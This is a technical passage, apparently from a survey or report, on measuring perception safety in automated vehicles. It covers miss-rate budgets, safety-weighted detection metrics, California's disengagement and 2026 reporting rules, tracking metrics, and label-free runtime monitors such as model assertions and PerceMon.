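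The final number corresponds to a crash every 126 hours, or about every 5,000 km, which no developer would accept. It looks small only because it is a rate per frame, and a frame lasts a tenth of a second. The bound is deliberately pessimistic and applies to a single research detector without a second sensor.

Almost 90% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector missed a smaller share of frames there than in other scenes. This is because the crowded sample has only 67 frames, so its miss rate needs a wide margin. At the measured rate of 4.5%, the formula in step 5 gives about one in 10 million, about 20,000 times lower than with the margin. A developer who wants to reduce the bound should therefore label more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector.

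The assumption that frames are independent is a more serious weakness. Salay and colleagues concede that if a detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, the 5.2% of frames that are missed would all come from 5.2% of cars, each missed in every frame. One approach in 19 would then be dangerous. The formula in step 5, which assumes independence, gives about one in 1.7 million for the same miss rate. A threshold on the frame miss rate is therefore of little use unless the developer also knows how misses cluster.

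The case study gives no value for the remainder for unidentified patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States. This assumes that automated vehicles crash in similar ways to human drivers. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template, with the same exposure and crash rate, to a detector with a perception monitor. It relies on a human safety expert to judge whether the remainder is acceptable.

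### Which misses should count

Recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, is the wrong metric for a safety threshold because it counts every miss equally. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compare missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with missing a vehicle 10 metres straight ahead on a collision course. Both misses reduce recall by the same amount. Sharath and Mehran (2021) argued in *A Literature Review of Performance Metrics of Automated Driving Systems* that metrics should include the threat an obstacle poses, since an error about a harmless obstacle may be acceptable.

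To account for distance and closing speed, Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake at each moment of a miss and record the peak. If the object moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *v* *t*)),

where *v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For a stationary pedestrian and a car at 50 km/h, a miss at 40 metres requires 2.7 m/s², which is moderate braking. If the miss continues to 20 metres, the requirement rises to 6.1 m/s², which falls in their most severe class.

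A perception threshold derived from a safety target can still ignore how long each error lasts. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) derived a limit on perception errors in motorway driving from a target of one severe collision per 100,000 hours, which is close to the human rate. In German traffic data, cars spent about a fifth of their time in situations where missing a vehicle ahead could lead to a collision, so perception could make five severe misses per 100,000 hours and still meet the target. But their model treats each frame as a new situation. As they point out, one miss lasting 500 frames then produces the same error rate as 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the long miss is far more dangerous.

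Oboril and colleagues call a perception error safety-relevant only when it changes the planner's safety decision, such as whether to make an emergency stop. Missing a car that is pulling away usually doesn't change that decision.

Weighting errors by consequence removes most of them from consideration. Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on two public datasets and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors. Many of the remaining errors were harmless too. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical braking requirement were outside the vehicle's path, and were counted only because the collision check ignored lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their metrics to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

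Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine the danger and the likely injury in one score. Each object has a criticality *c* between 0 and 1. For a vehicle on a collision course, it depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5))).

A TTC of one second gives a criticality near 1, and four seconds gives one near 0. Further terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and a pedestrian within about 5 to 6 metres automatically gets 1. A severity *I*, also between 0 and 1, comes from accident statistics and depends on factors such as impact speed and a pedestrian's age. The weight of a missed object is *w* = *c* × *I*. The object score is

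*S* = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / (16*c*₀ + 4*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ),

where object 0 is the worst case and object 1 the next worst. Detected objects need a weight of zero for perfect detection to score 1. Suppose a car detects nine distant vehicles with a criticality of 0.1 each and misses a pedestrian with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.8. Recall is 90%, but *S* is only 0.26. The full EPSM score also includes lane detection.

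Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 4,995 frames from 159 scenarios in the DeepAccident dataset, each ending in a collision. They used statistical models of a lidar and a lane detector instead of real ones, so the test shows how the metric behaves but doesn't measure the performance of any actual perception system. Mean recall was 0.950, while the mean object score was 0.697. In one scene, a car approaching from the left went undetected until it hit the automated vehicle. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the standard F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

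A safety-weighted score still depends on its designers' choices, such as the factors 16 and 4. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an older metric, first published in 2020, that gave the same DeepAccident frames a mean of 0.510. On the five-level scale in *EPSM*, 0.510 is "bad" and 0.697 is "good", so a developer cannot carry a threshold from one such metric to another.

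EPSM and the braking metric both require labelled data to identify which objects perception missed. Developers can use both metrics on labelled test data and on field recordings that people label afterwards, for example to decide which misses count against the pedestrian budget.

### False precision

A threshold of one in a million is imprecise because it comes from multiplying rough guesses. If the encounter rate and the share of misses that end in a collision could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the allowed rate of sustained misses could be anywhere from one in 9 million to 9 in a million. The limit for each of two independent channels varies less, from one in 3,000 to one in 333, because it is the square root of the joint rate.

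Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found deeper problems in a similar calculation in an annex to ISO 21448. All three of their objections apply to the pedestrian budget:

- Each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain. Suppose all sustained misses happen on unlit roads, where half of them end in a collision instead of one in ten. The collision rate would then be five times the budget even with the SPI exactly at its limit.
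- Several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm. A car can also hit a pedestrian whom it detected but whose speed it misjudged, so a target for all pedestrian collisions has to be divided among the causes.
- The factors depend on the system itself. If the robotaxis start serving a nightlife district and meet a pedestrian who requires a response every 2 miles, the allowed rate falls to one sustained miss in 5 million encounters.

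An explicit assumption can have its own SPI. Schubert and colleagues describe using SPIs to check whether the assumptions underlying a claim still hold. In the nightlife example, an SPI on the encounter rate would show within days that the old miss limit no longer met the target. A limit chosen by judgement would depend on the same encounter rate, but nobody would have recorded that assumption or monitored it. Werling and colleagues likewise call for field monitoring because the frequency of hazardous scenarios may shift, possibly because of the automated vehicles themselves.

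This reply works well for the encounter rate but poorly for the share of sustained misses that end in a collision, which the developer can hardly observe. The developer can instead follow Salay and colleagues and assume that every dangerous miss ends in a crash. The limit for the pedestrian budget then tightens to one sustained miss in 10 million encounters, and each of the two channels may miss only about one pedestrian in 3,200. This channel limit is about three times stricter, but it no longer depends on a number that field data could not confirm.

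## Disengagements and the reports that replaced them

A car does not log a pedestrian it fails to detect, so its own logs cannot show whether it is staying within the pedestrian budget. During testing, a safety driver may see the pedestrian and take over. The car then logs a disengagement, a switch from automated to human driving that either the driver or the system can start. The driver watches the road independently of the car's sensors, an advantage few other field measures have.

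California required companies to report disengagements every year, and Claims Journal (2020) called the published figures the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. The state dropped these reports in 2026 and now collects reports of other events.

### From a missed pedestrian to a line in a report

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h has about 1.7 seconds before it must brake for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. A missed detection will appear in a report as a perception problem only if four things happen.

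1. **The error affects the driving.** If perception finds her after half a second, the car brakes normally and nobody notices. If it never finds her but she stays on the kerb, the car drives past just as it should have.
2. **Someone notices.** The system can disengage itself only if it detects a problem, and a missed pedestrian usually gives it nothing to detect. That leaves the driver, who may also overlook a person in dark clothing.
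3. **The company judges the takeover reportable.** A driver who brakes after one second never learns whether perception would have found her a moment later. The company has to decide whether safety required the takeover or the driver was just being careful.
4. **Someone assigns the right cause.** An engineer who checks the object list will see that she is missing from it. Someone working from the driver's note may write only that the car failed to yield, which looks like a planning error.

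Suppose that in one year, perception misses 100 pedestrians for more than a second each. Twenty of these misses affect the driving, the driver takes over in 15 of those cases, the company reports 10 of the takeovers, and 6 of the reports mention perception. If only 3 reports mention perception the next year, perception may have improved, but drivers may also have waited longer before taking over, or the company may have read the reporting rule more narrowly.

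### California's annual reports

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* legally defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode that either followed a detected failure of the technology or occurred because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For driverless cars, the second condition applied when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the technology to be deactivated. Companies had to report every disengagement of either kind. One caused by a missed pedestrian would normally meet the second condition, since the car would not have detected a failure.

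Each report covered the year to 30 November. For every disengagement, the company stated the type of road, who had started the disengagement, whether the car had a driver, and the cause in plain language. It also reported each car's monthly mileage. The regulation gave weather, road conditions, construction, emergencies and collisions as examples of causes but did not mention perception, so each company chose its own words for perception failures.

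In the last reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California, of which 4.192 million were driverless, according to the California State Assembly. The figures below for three of the companies come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go…*, a critical press release by an advocacy group that draws on state data:

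| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These numbers are far too small to check the pedestrian budget, which allows one sustained miss per million encounters, or one per 10 million miles. All the companies together drove roughly 5 million miles with a safety driver that year, so if they all exactly met the budget, the state would see about one sustained miss every two years. Nearly all the reported takeovers must therefore have had other causes, such as shorter misses, planning errors or caution.

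The reports also covered a shrinking part of the driving. In the previous year, 552,895 of 4,498,066 test miles were driverless, according to *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The driverless share rose from 12% that year to nearly half the next. The test reports excluded commercial service. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than twice the test mileage that all companies reported over about the same period.

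### Sorting disengagements by cause

Researchers have used the written descriptions to estimate how many disengagements perception causes, but the estimate depends on the categories used in the reports. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015. It attributed 119 of them (35%) to a "perception discrepancy". It attributed another 55 to an "unwanted maneuver", which could mean that the planner chose poorly or that it had a wrong object list. If perception caused all 55, its share was 51%.

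Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, studied 5,328 disengagements by 144 vehicles over 1.1 million miles. They built a dictionary of phrases from the reports and used it to match each description to a type of fault. They attributed 64% of disengagements to machine-learning systems, but this figure combines perception with decision and control.

Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) analysed reports from 2014 to 2020 in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, using a pretrained language model instead of the dictionary. They attributed more than 75% of disengagements to errors in perception, localisation and mapping, planning or control. Test drivers initiated more than 80% of all disengagements. This would be expected if a system rarely detects its own errors, although drivers also take over when nothing is wrong.

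The increase from 64% to 75% doesn't show that the software got worse, because the second group of categories is wider and the reports come from different years. The mix of companies also affects the percentages. In the table above, Nuro drove 3% of the miles but had 56% of the disengagements, so a study that pooled these three companies would mostly describe Nuro's software and reporting style. A better language model can't solve this, since it can only classify what a company wrote. Both studies describe test fleets from 2020 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

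### Replaying a takeover in simulation

When a driver takes over, safety engineers can't observe what they most want to know, which is whether the car would have hit anything without the intervention. Developers try to find out through counterfactual simulation, in which they load the recorded scene into a simulator, remove the driver's intervention and let the automated driving software continue. If the simulated car touches another road user or an object, they count a simulated contact and estimate how severe it would have been.

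Google used this method for its 2015 report. In 69 of the 341 disengagements, the driver had taken over for safety reasons, and in simulation the car would have made contact in 13 of those 69. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) later reported 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, none of them likely to cause severe injury. Nearly all involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user.

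More than 60% of the contacts in that record therefore happened only in a simulator, and the number of simulated contacts depends on how the simulator models other people. After a takeover, the recording shows how a pedestrian reacted to a car that the human driver was already braking. If the car had kept coming, she might have stepped back or frozen. The engineers have to choose a model of her behaviour, and a model in which people jump aside quickly will produce fewer contacts.

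Perception errors also complicate replay. The simplest replay uses the object list the car recorded. If perception missed a pedestrian, she isn't on that list, and the simulated car can drive through the spot where she stood without registering a contact. If an engineer adds her by hand, the simulated car may detect her perfectly, which removes the error that caused the takeover. A valid replay has to rerun the perception software on sensor data for positions the real car never reached, and those data have to be realistic enough to reproduce the miss.

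Counterfactual simulation could still help check the pedestrian budget's assumption that one sustained miss in ten ends in a collision. A developer could replay every takeover in which perception had missed a pedestrian and count how many would have ended in a collision. Google's rate of 13 simulated collisions in 69 takeovers, or 19%, can't be used for this check because those takeovers had many different causes.

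The method does more harm when a company uses it to decide what to report. The Robot Report, which counted 6,570 disengagements in California for 2023, noted that some companies may leave out takeovers that simulation shows were unnecessary. Under the budget's assumption, nine of every ten sustained misses end without a collision. Filtering reports this way would remove all nine from the public record, even though a leading indicator should include them as early warnings.

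### Why company rates are not comparable

Zoox's cars drove three times as far per disengagement as Waymo's in the last reporting year, but this doesn't show that Zoox had better perception. The Robot Report notes that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. Companies also test on different roads and give their drivers different instructions. A company that tests new software in a crowded district at night will have more takeovers than one that repeats familiar daytime routes, and it may be learning more.

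Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for this reason. The California DMV itself warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about technological capability. Journalists and advocacy groups ranked companies anyway, which gave companies a reason to reduce their disengagement counts. The easiest way to do that is to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous.

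Tracking one company over time avoids some of these problems. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from 5,600 to 11,000 between the 2017 and 2018 reports, according to Robohub, and had reached 19,234 by the last report. Nuro's fell from 2,044 to 646 in one year. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the public data do not show whether it came from worse software, a new vehicle, harder routes or more cautious drivers.

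The developer can tell these explanations apart because it knows the software version, the route and the instructions given to the driver, and can compare the driver's reaction with the object list. An internal SPI might count only takeovers in which the driver reacted to a road user that perception had not reported, and allow at most two per 10,000 pedestrian encounters. This count would leave out pedestrians whom the driver also missed, but it would separate perception errors from planning errors and ordinary caution.

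### What California changed in April 2026

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, vehicle immobilisations and hard braking as the new safety metrics. Companies had to start reporting them 120 days after the rules took effect, so by December 2026 they have filed only a few months of data.

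California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Stakeholders had asked for the replacement, reports of system failures, according to the department's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The final statement records that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting. Companies argued that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons and have little to do with safety.

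The old regulation required reports only of detected failures and takeovers that safety required. The department's final statement wrongly describes it as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". A driver who switched to manual control at the end of a shift had nothing to report. Precautionary takeovers were harder to classify, because a driver can't know in advance whether waiting would have been safe, and some companies may have reported them all. That was a problem with how companies applied the definition, which the department could have clarified.

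The change matters for perception because the new definition has no clear equivalent of the old one's second situation, a takeover that safety required for any reason. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to report each takeover in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. This clearly corresponds only to the old definition's first situation, a detected failure.

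A missed pedestrian may fall into that gap. A company could argue that a miss with no broken component, the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers, is not a malfunction, and that a system that overlooked one person in an unusual posture still drives reliably on a sustained basis. A broader reading is also possible, since the new definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". How the change affects perception data depends on which reading the DMV enforces. Companies have a reason to prefer the narrow one, because they must submit the past year's system failures when they apply to extend a driverless testing permit.

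The new rule is stricter in one respect. Companies must report every system failure that led to a takeover, whatever their simulations predict about the outcome. This closes the loophole described above, at least for events that meet the definition.

### What the new measures reveal about perception

A system-failure report gives the time, the place and a plain-language account of the cause. The company must also assign the cause to a category, such as a type of software or hardware issue, weather or the actions of other road users. Since there is no category for perception, a pedestrian missed in heavy rain could appear under software or under weather. The DMV can demand more detail, including up to 30 seconds of sensor information from before the event and camera footage that shows which objects the system was tracking, but it has to do so case by case.

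Hard braking has a more precise definition. Companies must report any braking by the automated system that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and reduces speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Kaul and colleagues' braking formula from the previous section shows how this relates to late detection. For a car at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a stationary pedestrian and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the required deceleration exceeds 5 m/s² when the detection distance *R* is less than

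*v*² / (2 × 5) + 0.3*v* = 24.5 + 4.7 ≈ 29 metres.

A car that detects a pedestrian at 40 metres can brake at about 3.5 m/s², which does not have to be reported. If it detects her at 20 metres, it needs about 8 m/s², which does. The report must also give the distance and closing speed at the moment that triggered the braking, so an analyst can look for events that began unusually close to the object. Some of those will be late detections, but in others the pedestrian will have stepped out from behind a van and perception will have detected her as early as possible.

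The speed-limit condition excludes many of the streets where pedestrians are most common. If a car on a street with a 30 mph limit detects a person late and brakes at the last moment, the braking does not have to be reported. The DMV explains that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads and that a lower threshold would have included harmless manoeuvres. The condition makes sense if the main concern is rear-end collisions, but it is less suitable for finding late detections of pedestrians.

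Hard braking can also reveal false detections, such as a road sign mistaken for a vehicle. The report must state what type of object the system perceived, and "no recognized object" is one option. But if the system takes a shadow for a car, the report will list a vehicle, just as it would for a real one, because the data include no check on whether perception was right. The DMV limited the object field to what software can fill in automatically, after companies objected to the labour of manual review. It also dropped a proposed requirement that companies applying to change a driverless permit describe what had caused each braking event.

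Braking data don't capture the worst perception error, which is failing to detect a pedestrian. The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian it never detects, and if the safety driver brakes instead, the event doesn't count as braking by the automated system. A developer who made the detector less sensitive could therefore reduce both false alarms and hard braking while missing more people. Hard-braking counts are useful only alongside a measure of missed detections.

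### Fleets without a driver

A driverless car has no human driver to observe it independently and take over, so a developer can count requests for remote assistance and fallback stops instead. A remote assistant is a person who gives the car information or advice in a situation it can't manage, but does not drive it. A fallback stop brings the car to what the rules call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

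Remote-assistance requests give a developer information about objects that the perception system found difficult to interpret, but very little about objects it missed. Suppose a car stops because it can't determine whether a large plastic sheet across its lane is solid. It sends its camera images to an assistant, who replies that the car can drive over the sheet. The reply labels one difficult object, and a developer could collect thousands of such labels at little extra cost. But the car sends a request only when it detects its own uncertainty, so a pedestrian it doesn't detect at all won't trigger one.

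A change in the number of requests is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a new software version halves the number, the network may have learned to recognise more objects, or it may have become overconfident about objects it still gets wrong. The developer can tell which has happened by having people review a random sample of scenes in which the car did not request help.

California's testing rules make little use of this information. A company must describe in its safety case when its cars request remote assistance and how quickly the assistants respond, but its monthly reports do not include the number of requests. The company must report an event when the car is immobilised, which broadly means that it has stopped in a travel lane and cannot move on until a person intervenes. The company reports how long the car stood there, how people tried to move it, and whether it was blocking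 an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks. It does not have to give a cause, so the report can show that a stop was disruptive but not whether a plastic sheet, a failed sensor or a lost data connection led to it.

The same rules created one new source of evidence that does not depend on the car's own records. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV. An officer may, for example, see a car fail to yield to a pedestrian its sensors missed. Officers will see only a tiny fraction of such events, so the notices are more useful for finding individual failures than for estimating how often they happen.

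### Reporting duties elsewhere

US federal reporting starts with the crash, later in the chain of events than any of California's measures. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and they reported 927 in 12 months, according to the California State Assembly. California now collects copies of these reports for crashes in the state and will keep the June 2025 federal requirements in force even if the federal government withdraws them.

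Reporting rules elsewhere cover more than crashes. A 2022 European Union regulation requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report safety-critical occurrences in service, and the UN rules adopted in June 2026 require continuous monitoring and reporting of performance. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for regulating vehicles in use but leaves the detailed duties to secondary legislation.

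Britain's Department for Transport had already commissioned advice on what to measure. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) considered 15 leading indicators on behalf of TRL, a transport research company. They judged each indicator on criteria such as data availability and likely correlation with harm, then drew up two lists, one for an ideal world in which all the information was available and one for immediate use.

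Disengagements are on both lists. Perren and colleagues considered them a sign that something unexpected had happened and thought developers could learn a great deal from analysing them. California later abandoned the indicator, but it had published little more than a count and a short description. The TRL proposal would collect supporting information with each disengagement, including whether the vehicle reached a minimal risk condition, so the two positions are less opposed than they seem.

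Correct detection of objects appears only on the ideal list. Perren and colleagues thought it highly relevant to collisions but difficult to measure, because missed objects are "unknown occurrences". The list for immediate use instead includes disengagements, traffic offences, speed and acceleration, and distance from other road users. Distance is also limited as a measure of perception, because a car would need data from a roadside camera or another vehicle to measure how close it came to a person it did not detect.

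They also proposed a way to test whether a leading indicator is worth keeping. Analysts would review each event that crossed the threshold and classify it as harm, a clear risk such as a near-collision, or a false alarm. In their example, 10% of events are collisions, 60% are near-collisions and 30% are false alarms, so the indicator finds seven times as many relevant events as a count of collisions. If the other 90% were all false alarms, the indicator would add nothing to that count. California could apply this test to its hard-braking reports, but someone would have to review the recordings, and companies persuaded the DMV to remove that manual work.

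For detection, Perren and colleagues suggested looking for signs in the vehicle's data, such as changes in an object's classification or a gap between predicted and actual paths, or running a separate monitoring system alongside the automated one. These signs don't require a safety driver or a takeover, and the car produces them on every trip.

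## Track fragmentation, identity switches and flicker

A pedestrian who crosses the road in front of an automated car should produce one track. It should start when she comes into view, keep the same identity and class, and move at walking pace. If the track breaks in two, jumps sideways or alternates between pedestrian and cyclist, perception has probably made an error. Software can check for these signs without ground-truth labels.

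### How a tracker builds a track

Most trackers that work in three dimensions use tracking by detection, which means that they link the boxes from a separate detector across frames. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immortal Tracker*, describe the usual loop. For a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s and a sensor that delivers ten frames a second, it works like this:

1. **Predict.** The tracker estimates where each tracked object should be in the new frame. The pedestrian should be 14 cm further along her path.
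2. **Associate.** The tracker measures how well each new detection fits each prediction, often by how much the two boxes overlap. It then pairs them so that the total fit is as good as possible, and rejects pairs that fit badly.
3. **Update.** A track with a matching detection moves to a position that combines the detection and the prediction. A track without one moves to its predicted position, which is ride-through.
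4. **Start.** A detection that fits no existing track starts a new one, usually on probation until more detections confirm it.
5. **Delete.** A track ends after a set number of frames without a match, typically fewer than five.

One missed frame usually does no damage because ride-through bridges it, but longer runs of misses cause damage. Pang, Li and Wang (2021), in *SimpleTrack*, give the example of an object detected with confidence scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 in successive frames. A tracker that ignores scores below 0.5 has nothing to match in the third and fourth frames and deletes the track. In the fifth frame it starts a new track with a new identity. Engineers call the break fragmentation and the change of identity an identity switch.

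Other detection errors also damage tracks. A box in the wrong place may not overlap the prediction, which has the same effect as a miss. The tracker can match a false detection beside the pedestrian to her track, pulling the track away from her. If two people pass close together, the tracker may swap their tracks and assign a walking speed to someone who is standing still. A wrong label makes the class flicker, and a confidence score that hovers around the threshold makes the object itself flicker.

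Broken tracks are much more common than swapped ones. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of labelled drives, Pang and Li's group traced 95% of identity switches for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians to tracks that had ended too early. Wang and colleagues found that early endings caused 2,890 of the 2,891 vehicle identity switches made by a widely used tracker. An unexpected break therefore mainly indicates lost detections, although many are lost because something blocks the view or too few laser pulses reach the object.

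### Metrics that count tracking errors

Three standard metrics compare a tracker's output with labelled tracks. Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy (MOTA) adds up missed detections (FN), false detections (FP) and identity switches (IDSW), and divides the total by the number of labelled objects in all frames (GT):

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / GT.

IDF1 pairs each labelled track with at most one predicted track for the whole recording. IDTP is the number of detections that agree within these pairs. IDFN counts the remaining labelled objects and IDFP the remaining predicted ones:

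IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP).

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argued that MOTA gives too much weight to detection and IDF1 too much to association. Their Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA) balances the two:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA), with DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP).

TP is the number of correct detections. AssA is the average of TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA) over all correct detections. For each correct detection, TPA counts the correct detections of the same object in the same track. FNA counts the frames in which the tracker missed that object or gave it another identity, and FPA counts the detections in the same track that belong to something else. The final score averages HOTA over 19 thresholds for how closely a box must fit the object.

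Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames and every reported box fits her perfectly. The metrics then give these scores:

| What the tracker does | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects her in every frame, but switches her identity halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Keeps her identity, but misses 10 scattered frames | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Keeps her identity, but misses 10 frames in a row | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

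An identity switch barely changes MOTA, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises reporting IDF1 or HOTA alongside it. But none of the three distinguishes ten scattered misses from a full second without a detection, which is far more dangerous. Luiten and colleagues, who introduced HOTA, note that priorities depend on the use. A driver-assistance system has to detect every pedestrian, but linking the detections correctly over a long period may matter less.

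All three metrics need labels, because false negatives (FN) and ground truth (GT) are counts of objects that were really there. Identity switches are also undefined without labels. If track 12 ends and track 15 starts half a second later and a metre away, the two tracks could belong to one pedestrian or to two people, one of whom walked behind a van.

### Signals that need no labels

A developer can instead count events that a real object should rarely produce. Each has harmless causes as well:

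| Signal | Possible perception error | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The class changes within a track | The detector does not recognise the object | A cyclist dismounts and walks |
| A track starts very close to the car | Perception missed the object until then | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van |
| An object makes an impossible jump | The track has moved to a different object | The estimate corrects itself after an occlusion |
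| A track contains gaps | The detector lost the object | A passing lorry hid it |

The thresholds for the second and third signals can come from physics. A car at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop, so a pedestrian track that starts in its path at 12 metres began too late for braking alone to prevent a collision. A pedestrian track that moves 2 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart implies a speed of 72 km/h, which is faster than anyone can run.

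The exposure measure needs to be chosen as carefully as the thresholds. If a fleet moves to a busier district, class changes per mile will rise because the cars track more people, but class changes per hour of pedestrian tracking would stay the same unless classification got worse.

### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) generalises such checks into model assertions, short functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how likely or severe an error is. Its flicker assertion allows an object to appear or disappear at most once within a chosen period. With a one-second period, a car may drive into view, but it may not appear, vanish and reappear within that second. The appear assertion flags an object that has no detections in nearby frames.

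They ran both assertions on night-time video from a street camera and checked 50 random alarms from each by hand. The detector had made an error in 96% of the flicker alarms and 88% of the appear alarms. Some errors had confidence scores as high as the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

These are good results for rules that take at most 60 lines of code, but with a sample of only 50, the 88% figure has a plausible range of roughly 76% to 95%. Objects also pass behind one another more often in the view from a moving car than in the view from a street camera, which should produce more false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, so it doesn't measure how many errors raised no alarm.

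The frame rate limits these checks too. Kang and Raghavan's team could not use the flicker assertion on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, because its labelled frames are half a second apart. A four-frame gap at ten frames a second can fall entirely between two labelled frames.

Handwritten rules also miss errors in unbroken tracks. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system that learns from existing labels what sizes and speeds are normal for each class. It assigns a likelihood to each box and movement, averages the log-likelihoods over each track, and ranks the least likely tracks first. The researchers removed errors that the flicker, appear and overlap rules had already found, then checked Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates in each of five scenes. Of these, 82% were real errors,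 compared with 42% for a method that selected detections with uncertain confidence.

Fixy also found a motorcycle that human labellers and an internal audit had overlooked. It was close to the car, but other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second. A developer who dismissed every short track as a ghost would discard real objects like this one.

### Rules in temporal logic

A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must hold before, after or until something else. Ordinary versions describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and brake pressure, but the number of objects a perception system outputs varies from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds statements about every object in a frame, or at least one, and can refer to the objects' classes, identities and confidence scores. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents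 a tool that checks TQTL statements while the car is driving. The tool also supports an extension of TQTL that covers the positions and overlap of bounding boxes.

One of their rules requires consistent detections. In words, if the system is confident about an object that is well inside the image, it must also have detected that object with reasonable confidence in the previous frame. In slightly simplified symbols:

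∀*a*: (*P*(*a*) > 0.8 ∧ inside(*a*)) ⇒ previous(∃*b*: *b* = *a* ∧ *P*(*b*) > 0.7).

Here *P* is the confidence score, and *b* = *a* means that both detections have the same identity. The condition about being inside the image prevents alarms for objects that enter at the edge, but not for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image.

This rule checks the frames before a confident detection, so it registers a gap only when the object is detected again. A gap of 17 frames produces one violation, the same as a gap of one frame, and an object that is never detected again produces none. An SPI based on the number of violations would therefore be a poor measure of the gaps that matter most.

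Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon in a driving simulator but reported only its speed. Checking a rule took about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects in view. They did not report how many alarms were correct, so the evidence for precision comes from Kang's two studies.

A violated rule also does not show which component failed. A jump in a track could come from the detector, the tracker or the car's estimate of its own position. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) connects many such tests in a graph and calculates the smallest set of faulty components that would explain all the results. In simulation, the monitors usually needed less than five milliseconds and could give enough warning to stop the car in realistic scenarios.

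### Ride-through and clustered misses

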